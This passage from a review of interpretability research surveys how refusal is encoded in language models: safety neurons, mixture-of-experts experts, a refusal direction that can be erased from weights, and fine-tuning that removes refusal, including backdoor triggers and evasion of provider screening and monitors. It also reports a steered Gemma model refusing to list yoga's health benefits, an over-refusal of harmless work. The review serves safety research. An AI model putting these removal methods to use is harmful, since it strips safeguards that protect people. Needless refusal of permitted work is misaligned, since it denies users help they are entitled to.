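For four of the Qwen3 models, the researchers could examine the base version, from before safety training, and found that the same neuron already separated most harmful requests from harmless ones. In three of these base models it reacted to harmful words such as "bomb," while in the finished models it reacted at the end of the user's message, just before the answer begins. The researchers conclude that safety training connected an existing detector to refusal instead of building a new one. In ordinary text, four of the Qwen3 neurons responded most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material, so they don't appear to handle only refusal.

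### Switching off fifty neurons

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) did switch neurons off in one of the seven models, Qwen3-4B. It set the output of 50 of the model's 350,208 neurons (0.014%) to zero, then measured the gap between the scores the model gave to words that usually begin a refusal and those it gave to words that usually begin a compliant answer. The gap shrank by 64%. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

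In the reverse test, copying the activations of these 50 neurons from harmful requests into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless requests tested. The neurons therefore seem both necessary for most of the refusal signal and sufficient to produce it.

However, the full answers show that switching off the 50 neurons rarely made the model comply. Liu and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests, and the type of response changed for 80% of them, but the model complied with only three and included a disclaimer each time. In 57% of cases, it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, often followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. Another 18% of the responses were vague. They conclude that the neurons control the wording of a refusal, while the tendency not to help comes from elsewhere in the network and remained even with 500 neurons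 switched off.

That conclusion depends on how one classifies the answers. In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers generated only 60 tokens of each answer and counted 12 of 14 refusals as having turned into compliance. That rate is hard to reconcile with three in 520. A warning that begins by discussing the topic can look like compliance if the answer stops early, which may explain part of the difference. Such warnings also cast some doubt on the earlier pruning results, because a judge that looks only for refusal phrases could count them as compliance.

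Setting 50 neurons to zero and forcing one neuron to an extreme value thus gave very different results in the same model. The two studies chose neurons in different parts of the network, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, we would expect such a difference if many parts of the model contribute to refusal and a large enough change to one of them can outweigh the rest.

Switching off 50 neurons also had different effects in different model families. The refusal signal fell by 39% in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, but didn't fall in Gemma 2, however many neurons the researchers removed. Within Qwen3-4B, refusals of different kinds of harmful requests relied on partly different neurons. The most important neurons for requests about suicide overlapped by 66% with the general set, and switching off the general set made the model refuse seven of 17 such requests that it had previously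 answered unclearly.

Other researchers read similar experiments as evidence that safety is located in a few specialized neurons. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), which compares languages, disabling selected neurons sharply increased attack success, while disabling random ones barely affected it. Languages with less training text had fewer such neurons and weaker safety. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found the same contrast in a model that handles images as well as text, and argues that the selected neurons do more than produce stock refusals. The random controls in both studies show that the selected neurons matter far more than average ones, but not that they do nothing else or that the rest of the network plays no part.

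### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few subnetworks, called experts, to process each token, so refusal might depend on only a handful of experts. *SAFEX* (2025) looked for experts that were consistently active on plain harmful requests but not on the same requests reworded to get past refusal, then prevented the router from choosing those experts.

| Model | Experts disabled | Experts the router can choose from | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
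|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The drop of 22 points in the first row is large for 0.2% of the experts, but the model still refused more than 70% of the harmful requests. Rewording the requests, with every expert in place, lowered its refusal rate much more, to 45.2%. An expert is also far bigger than a neuron. Twelve experts in this model hold up to about 60 million weights, and two experts in Mixtral hold up to about 360 million, more than Wei and colleagues deleted from Llama 2.

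Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, doubt that the router's choices reveal where refusal comes from. In Mixtral, OLMoE and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, they first subtracted a refusal direction from the combined output of a whole layer, which raised attack success to between 66% and 94%. They then computed a direction from one expert's output and subtracted that instead.

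A single expert's direction achieved 78% of the whole-layer effect on average when the researchers could take it from any suitable layer, but only 54% when they took it from the place where the whole-layer method worked best. With the free choice of layer, the result ranged from 27% to 112% depending on the model and system prompt. Single experts therefore carry much of the refusal signal, but in most cases some of it bypasses them. When the system prompt contained safety instructions, directions from the place where the whole-layer method worked best recovered even less of the effect, which suggests that the attention parts of the layers handle some of those instructions.

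Marbut and colleagues also found that in GPT-OSS, but not in the other models tested, the experts that the router chose more often for harmful requests gave better directions than randomly chosen experts. They suggest that these experts may recognize harmful requests, while others produce the refusal. *SAFEX* selected its experts more narrowly, by comparing plain requests with reworded ones, so its results could still hold for the experts it disabled.

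### Does safety have a location of its own?

If a few weights handled safety and nothing else, a developer could guard them and let customers change the rest. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set out three conditions for such a set of weights. Changing the weights should change the model's safety, the model's other abilities should survive the change, and researchers should find roughly the same weights whichever harmful requests they use. Most earlier work had tested only the first two conditions.

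They applied four published methods, including those of Wei and colleagues, to ten different sets of harmful requests. They measured agreement by dividing the number of weights that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in any:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}$$

For the Wei methods, overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across four models. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 after the researchers removed weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks. For a method that selects whole neurons, overlap dropped from about 0.5 or 0.6 to below 0.2. A method that selects layers gave no usable result because the researchers couldn't reproduce its published findings.

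Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict, however, since a weight that one of the ten regions leaves out no longer counts as shared. Suppose all ten regions are the same size, a fraction $c$ of each is common to all, and the remainders don't overlap at all. The overlap is then

$$\frac{c}{c + 10(1-c)}$$

which is about 0.2 when $c$ is 0.71. A score that looks low is therefore compatible with a large common core, and it is far higher than chance would produce for regions that cover a few percent of a model. The better-supported conclusion is that the edges of the region depend on the requests. With the Wei methods, sets of requests about similar harms gave more similar regions, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for suicide.

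In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and subtracted each base model's weights from those of the finished model. The difference, $\Delta_A = W_{\text{finished}} - W_{\text{base}}$, is everything that later training changed. They extracted its strongest directions and tested whether these were specific to safety. Because ordinary later training teaches much besides refusal, they repeated the test with models they had trained only on safe answers.

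Next they trained the models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new change $\Delta$ lay along the strongest directions:

$$E = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of the change that lies along those directions. That part was about the same share of the change in harmful training as in mathematics training, though it should have been larger in harmful training if the directions were specific to safety. Compared with keeping an equal share along random directions, keeping only that part made the model better at mathematics after mathematics training and more harmful after harmful training. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

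The researchers also mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and tried to filter out the harm by removing those directions from the resulting change. This lowered mathematical ability along with harmfulness, which is a problem for defenses that rely on such a filter. However, the harm was modest to begin with. In the largest Qwen model, training on the mixture raised the harmfulness score from 1.30 to only 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5.

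Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful requests and mathematics problems produced overlapping activation patterns, and that two sets of harmful requests didn't always resemble each other more than they resembled the mathematics problems. This is compatible with the finding that a single neuron sorts harmful requests almost as well as a dedicated classifier. Their comparison used the directions along which activations vary most, and a signal can separate two groups of requests very well while accounting for little of the total variation.

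The papers on the two sides of this dispute disagree less than their titles suggest. Some weights and neurons clearly matter much more for refusal than for ordinary tasks, while randomly chosen ones do not. This could be true even if safety training worked mostly through directions that other learning also uses. There is much weaker evidence for a self-contained safety component that a developer could isolate and protect. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified, later fine-tuning could still remove refusal by changing other weights.

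If altering part of a model ends refusal, that alone is little evidence that refusal is stored there. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that had stopped refusing after brief training on harmless examples. The signal for refusal still grew as harmful requests passed through the layers, but the signal for compliance grew faster and overtook it. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut attack success by half without changing any weights, which suggests that the training had not erased what the model had learned about refusing.

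## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

If the contributions of many neurons to refusal add up along a single direction in the space of activations, a researcher could switch refusal off by erasing the activations' component along that direction, without identifying any of the neurons. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of the 13 chat models they tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Later researchers agree that erasing one direction can remove much of a model's refusal, but they dispute whether there is only one such direction and whether it represents harm or only the decision to refuse.

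### Finding and erasing the direction

The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Individual requests differ in topic, length and wording, but most of these differences cancel out in the averages, leaving whatever separates the two sets. Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit vector $r$, which keeps only the direction of the difference.

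Any list of activations $x$ has a component along $r$, written $r \cdot x$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Erasing the direction means subtracting that component:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

If $x = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, the component of $x$ along $r$ is $3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 = 3$, so $x' = (3, 4) - 3\,(1, 0) = (0, 4)$. The edit sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. In a real model, the direction is spread over many entries. With $r = (0.8, 0.6)$, the component is 4.8 and $x'$ is $(-0.84, 1.12)$. Both numbers change, although the edit still removes only one direction.

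Arditi and colleagues removed $d$ from the activations at every layer and every token, so it could never reappear in the residual stream. The models then refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers instead added $d$ to the activations at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by taking $d$ out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activations.

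The refusal direction also helped explain why adding certain strings to a harmful request can stop a model from refusing. In a small Qwen model, one such string lowered activations along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left them high. With the string that stopped refusal, the attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This was one string in one model, so other strings may work differently.

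### One direction is not one weight

The permanent edit changed up to 23.4 billion weights in the models that Coalson and colleagues tested, because the direction has thousands of entries, nearly all nonzero. Each matrix that writes to the residual stream has a row of weights for every entry. Removing the direction changes the row for every nonzero entry, just as erasing $(0.8, 0.6)$ changed both numbers in the example.

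The edit is also small in that it erases only one dimension of the residual stream. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, the other 4,095 can still carry information. This helps explain why changing billions of weights can do so little damage to a model's other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points.

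Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell more consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in those models. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

### Where erasing it works less well

The success rates varied widely between model families. The results below come from 159 harmful requests and show how much the system prompt mattered:

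| Model (billions of weights) | Unmodified model, default system prompt | Direction erased, default system prompt | Direction erased, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7) | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 (13) | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 (70) | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen (7) | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen (14) | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen (72) | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 system prompt contains explicit safety instructions, while the Qwen prompt is minimal. Further tests suggested that this difference in wording doesn't fully explain the gap, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general. A system prompt offers little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who edits the weights can also leave out the prompt.

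Young tried a one-direction edit on newer models and measured how many of 972 harmful requests they still refused:

| Family | Older release: refusals before / after | Newer release: refusals before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.5 (2024): 76.8% / 47.4% | 3.8 (2026): 89.9% / 74.3% |
| Gemma | 2 (2024): 88.3% / 73.8% | 4 (2026): 89.3% / 90.1% |
| OLMo | 2 (2025): 83.2% / 33.5% | 3.1 (2025): 84.1% / 68.3% |
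| Mistral Small | 2409 (2024): 55.7% / 32.8% | 3.2 (2025): 73.6% / 28.5% |

The edit did nothing useful to Gemma 4 and left most refusals in place in Qwen3.8, but it worked better on the newer Mistral model than on the older one. A less restricted search could lower refusal further, because Young gave every search the same limited number of attempts and capped how far the model's ordinary answers could drift. Repeated searches on smaller models gave results with a standard deviation of about nine points.

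A failed edit doesn't prove that a model lacks a controlling direction. A refined edit, also based on one direction, reduced refusals to 14.0% in Qwen3.8 and 40.4% in Gemma 4. One direction is more likely to be insufficient in Olmo 3.1, which still refused 65.0% of the requests after the refined edit but only 10.8% after a rank-50 edit. However, the two edits differed in more than rank, so the number of directions may not explain the gap.

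### Cones of directions

Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof. It showed that each model had at least one direction with these effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained directions to meet two requirements, instead of finding them by averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it had to end the refusal of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

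Erasing the trained directions worked about as well as erasing the averaged ones, and the drop in scores on the test of common misconceptions was 40% smaller on average. Part of the original drop therefore came from how Arditi and colleagues estimated their direction, not from removing refusal.

The researchers then looked for whole regions filled with such directions. They described each region as a cone, built from perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

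$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}\}$$

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Any mixture of the vectors without negative amounts should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all their models. The directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. Larger models may have more room for these directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights and 1,536 in the one with 1.5 billion.

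A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it uses only one mechanism to decide whether to refuse. For example, a model with two activations might refuse whenever their sum is above 5, and a harmful request might produce $(3, 3)$. Erasing the direction $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 3)$, so the sum falls to 3 and the model complies. Erasing $(0, 1)$ has the same result, and erasing $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves $(-0.36, 0.48)$, with a sum of 0.12. Every direction between the two axes has the required effects, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone.

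Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also tested whether different directions work independently. Erasing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers can mix them. Suppose the next layer adds the second activation to the first, so that $(3, 4)$ becomes $(7, 4)$. Erasing the second activation beforehand makes the result $(3, 0)$, so the first activation ends up at 3 instead of 7. The researchers found that erasing either the averaged direction or a trained direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

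They then required that erasing one direction leave the other equally strong at every layer. Several directions met this requirement, and erasing any one of them worked much better than erasing a random direction, although success declined as the researchers searched for more. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, erasing these directions together worked better with each one added, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the averaged direction. Erasing several averaged directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

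These results are good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal, but the signals could still combine into a single decision, as the two activations do in the example. The researchers also trained all their directions toward the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect on behavior but left open what it represents, noting that it might be harm or danger. This matters because removing a representation of harm could leave the model unable to recognize harmful requests, a greater loss than if it still recognized them but answered anyway.

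Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark where the model's answer begins. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers focused on the exceptions. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for accepted requests. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request and those for refused requests by the end of the prompt.

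Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No." On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to switch the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No."

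The researchers interpret this as evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. But many refusals also begin with "No", so a direction that only promotes refusal words would produce the same answer whatever the model's judgment. When a reader raised a similar point under the post presenting *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing refusal words directly. The test therefore shows clearly that the harmfulness direction isn't just a push toward refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged.

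*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that erasing the refusal direction in a seven-billion-weight OLMo 3 model cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero. The model's moral judgment score fell from 0.75 to 0.73, and a simple classifier could still read moral content from its activations perfectly.

Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs to see what influenced refusal. In OLMo 3, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment depended on much more of what the model represents about right and wrong. In a Llama 3.1 model, refusal appeared to depend on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 was unclear. Refusal's dependence on a narrow signal may therefore be specific to some models rather than a general result of refusal training.

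Refusal can also fall sharply without any change to the weights. *Recurrent-depth models* run the same layers in several loops before producing a token, and someone can set them to run fewer loops. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that one model limited to a single loop kept 96% of its ability to detect harm but only 16% of its measured refusal behavior. In all three models tested, refusal fell much further than harm detection. The models' ordinary abilities also declined, and only one model clearly lost refusal faster than it lost those abilities.

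To compare directions, researchers usually calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). The model detected harm in its middle layers, but the change associated with refusal was largest in the late ones. *HARC* (2026), which studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, found that the harm and refusal directions were close together in the middle layers and separated most in the late ones. The studies used different models and didn't measure quite the same thing, but in both, the separation was clearest in the late layers.

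The form of a question also affects how strongly the refusal direction appears. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 3.1 model questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards in both open and multiple-choice form. When the model read open questions that it usually refused, its activations had a cosine of about 0.11 or 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the cosine was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. The model almost never refused a multiple-choice question, and it answered about as accurately whether or not it would have refused the open version. The evidence from a second model, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker.

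### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when a question is too vague, asks for something the model can't do, or assumes the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with seven to nine billion weights.

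In the Gemma model, the cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, though some pairs were close to perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so directions with a cosine of 0.5 are distinct but have a lot in common. Refusals on safety or policy grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.

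Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. At the strengths the researchers chose, each direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The exceptions were in the other two models, where the direction for incomplete requests produced refusal rates of only 47% to 70%. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues also tested weaker additions. They report that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together for every direction, a little more gradually when the direction came from a kind of refusal unrelated to safety.

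The directions did change how the models refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led to refusals emphasizing that it was an AI, and the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Others produced moral objections or warnings about the law.

Erasing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing, for three of the 11 directions and for a mixed direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal.

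| Direction erased | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, no direction for a single kind of refusal stopped more than 14.1% of refusals, but the mixed direction stopped 81.1%. The paper also says that erasing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low numbers in the first row.

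Averaging may explain why the mixture works so well. Suppose each of the 11 directions combines one shared component with a component of its own, in equal parts:

$$d_i = \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,c + \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,s_i$$

If the individual components $s_i$ are perpendicular to one another and to $c$, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the range that the researchers found. The shared component accounts for half of each direction's squared length, but 92% of the squared length of the average of all 11, because averaging shrinks the individual components. Erasing the average would therefore remove the shared component much more cleanly than erasing any single direction.

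The researchers found a similar structure when they broke the activations down into smaller features. A small group of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger group was active in only one or a few. So refusal involves more than one direction, although the mixture that removes most of it is itself a single direction. Results from three models of this size may not hold for much larger ones.

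### Complying while the refusal direction stays active

Coalson and colleagues tested whether every successful attack suppresses the refusal direction in a Vicuna model with 13 billion weights. If so, the direction would at least be a reliable sign of whether the model's safety behavior was intact. They computed the refusal direction in the unmodified model, then measured its cosine similarity to the activations for harmful requests after different attacks.

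Erasing the direction necessarily reduced the cosine to zero at every layer. Adding a string of characters to the request lowered it, as Arditi and colleagues had seen in Qwen. After the bit flips, the cosine stayed close to the unmodified model's value across the layers, even though the model complied with most harmful requests.

The researchers also compared activations in the last layer of a Qwen2 model. In the unmodified model, harmful and harmless requests formed two separate groups. Erasing the refusal direction moved most of the harmful requests close to the harmless ones. The bit flips left the harmful requests in their own group, so the model still represented the two kinds of request differently, although it now answered both.

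Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips may strengthen activations that lead to an answer instead of weakening those that lead to a refusal. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its compliance signal, and a harmful request produces a refusal signal of 6 and a compliance signal of 4. The model would comply if the refusal signal fell to 0 or if the compliance signal rose to 9, but only the first change is visible in the refusal signal. The brief fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues studied seems to have worked by strengthening the compliance signal.

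The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, since the researchers didn't isolate a compliance signal or test whether suppressing it would restore refusal. They also made the comparison along the refusal direction in only one model. That comparison still shows that a model can lose its safety behavior while its refusal direction stays active, so an operator who monitored only that direction could miss the attack.

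## How little fine-tuning is enough?

To flip the right bits, force the right neuron or erase the right direction, someone first has to find it. Fine-tuning doesn't require this. The person supplies examples of the answers they want, and training determines how each weight changes. A single training step has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $L$ is a number that falls as the example answers become more likely. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the effect of each weight on $L$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient has an entry for every weight, so one step on one example can change all of them. "A little fine-tuning" may mean few examples, few steps or a low-rank change. None of these implies that few weights changed.

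### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and without access to its weights, and a Llama 2 chat model with downloadable weights. They tested both on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that received a 5.

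Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. In Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100. The ten-example run on Llama 2 took five training steps, but it was full fine-tuning, so all seven billion weights could change.

The researchers then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but were meant to weaken refusal. These worked almost as well. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to as many as 87.3% of the test requests, and Llama 2 to as many as 72.1%. The test requests followed the same format as the training examples, which may have helped. The effect grew with more passes over the same ten examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

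OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop any of this in 2023. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 openly harmful examples but none of the 10 harmless-looking ones.

Providers have added checks since then. According to Microsoft's March 2025 documentation, a training job fails if its data contain harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft tests the finished model for safety before the customer can use it. OpenAI seems to run similar safety tests, judging by *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a complaint on its user forum. The customer's earlier model had passed, but a new one trained on the same data failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that such tests can also reject acceptable models.

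Both kinds of check can miss an attack. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the training data can look innocuous, and that the finished model can behave well until a request contains a trigger known only to the attacker. Qi and colleagues had already built such a model from GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% of the same requests with it. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) cites a later attack that got past OpenAI's screening and reduced GPT-4o's refusals by up to 95.8%.

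By June 2026, OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and was winding it down, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. This gradually phases out the access that Qi and colleagues used, but only at OpenAI, and it does not affect models whose weights are public.

### Harmless training data

Customers can weaken a model's refusal by accident when they fine-tune it for their own business. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, the share of its answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. Llama 2's share rose from below 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%. Both collections had thousands of examples but did much less damage than ten examples designed to weaken refusal. Refusal weakened unevenly across topics, with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political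 campaigning consistently among those the models answered more often.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports much larger losses with only 100 harmless examples. It compares full fine-tuning with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices. The table gives attack success on harmful requests and accuracy on a four-option general-knowledge test, averaged over two runs.

| Model (billions of weights) | Fine-tuning | Attack success: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples | Knowledge: before / 100 / 5,000 |
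|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | Full | 6.2% / 75.4% / 71.2% | 68.6% / 55.0% / 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | Low-rank | 6.2% / 2.4% / 44.8% | 68.6% / 68.2% / 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | Full | 7.3% / 63.6% / 57.9% | 74.3% / 69.7% / 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | Low-rank | 7.3% / 4.5% / 9.1% | 74.3% / 74.2% / 71.7% |

The paper calls the loss of general ability mild, which is fair for Qwen2.5 after 100 examples but not for Llama 3.1. Llama's score on the knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost almost a third of its margin over guessing. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama scored barely better than guessing, so an attack success rate of 71.2% is a poor measure of how useful it would be to someone misusing it.

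Low-rank training protected both models' safety behavior at 100 examples but failed to protect Llama 3.1's at 5,000. The added matrices may limit how much a short run can change the model, while a longer run can still change it enough to remove the safety behavior.

Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably protect the models. Training on about 10,000 additional safety examples reduced attack success to zero in both models, but full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6% in Llama 3.1 and 67.5% in Qwen2.5. Without the extra safety training, attack success after the same fine-tuning was 75.4% in Llama 3.1 and 63.6% in Qwen2.5.

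One earlier explanation was that a few unusual examples in an otherwise harmless dataset cause most of the loss of safety behavior. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that should interfere least with refusal. With one selection method, attacks on Llama 3.1 then succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for random examples. The choice of examples matters, but ordinary ones are enough to weaken refusal.

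### A thousand altered samples

In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama 3.1 model on ten times as many harmless examples but weakened its safety behavior far less. On the 330 requests written by Qi and colleagues, a judge model rated 79% of the fine-tuned model's answers safe, down from 92%. The two studies used different judges and training methods, so I don't think their results contradict each other.

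 The number of examples doesn't settle the outcome by itself.

The result in the title needed samples that the researchers had altered to interfere with refusal. Their content was harmless, but they were closer to the ten harmless-looking examples of 2023 than to a customer's ordinary data. Fine-tuning on them reduced the share of safe answers to 39% in Llama 3.1, from 99% to 46% in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, and from 95% to 58% in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights.

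The study covers 16 models, but only the 13 open-weight ones were fine-tuned on 1,000 samples. The three closed models, from Google and OpenAI, were fine-tuned on all 52,000. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of safe answers fell from 97% to 52%.

Training on only 100 or 200 altered samples barely changed refusal in the two models tested, and placing up to ten of them in the prompt without training had no effect. Low-rank training was also too weak to change refusal in some models. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS much worse at writing database queries, while the Gemma 2 models kept most of their skill.

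### Freezing the weights behind refusal

If refusal depends on particular weights, freezing them during fine-tuning might protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this on the smaller of their two Llama 2 models. They ranked the weights by importance for refusal, froze the highest-ranked ones, and trained the rest on harmless examples. The table shows attack success afterward.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
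|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples. With 50 examples, it made no difference until the researchers froze two thirds of the model, which left more than two billion weights free to change. Even then, attack success fell only from 91% to 85%.

The percentages in this table may be too high, because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) avoids phrase matching because it misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on each model's style. The comparison between rows is probably more reliable than the individual percentages.

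Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes through the network that bypass the original ones. A stronger signal for compliance would be one such route.

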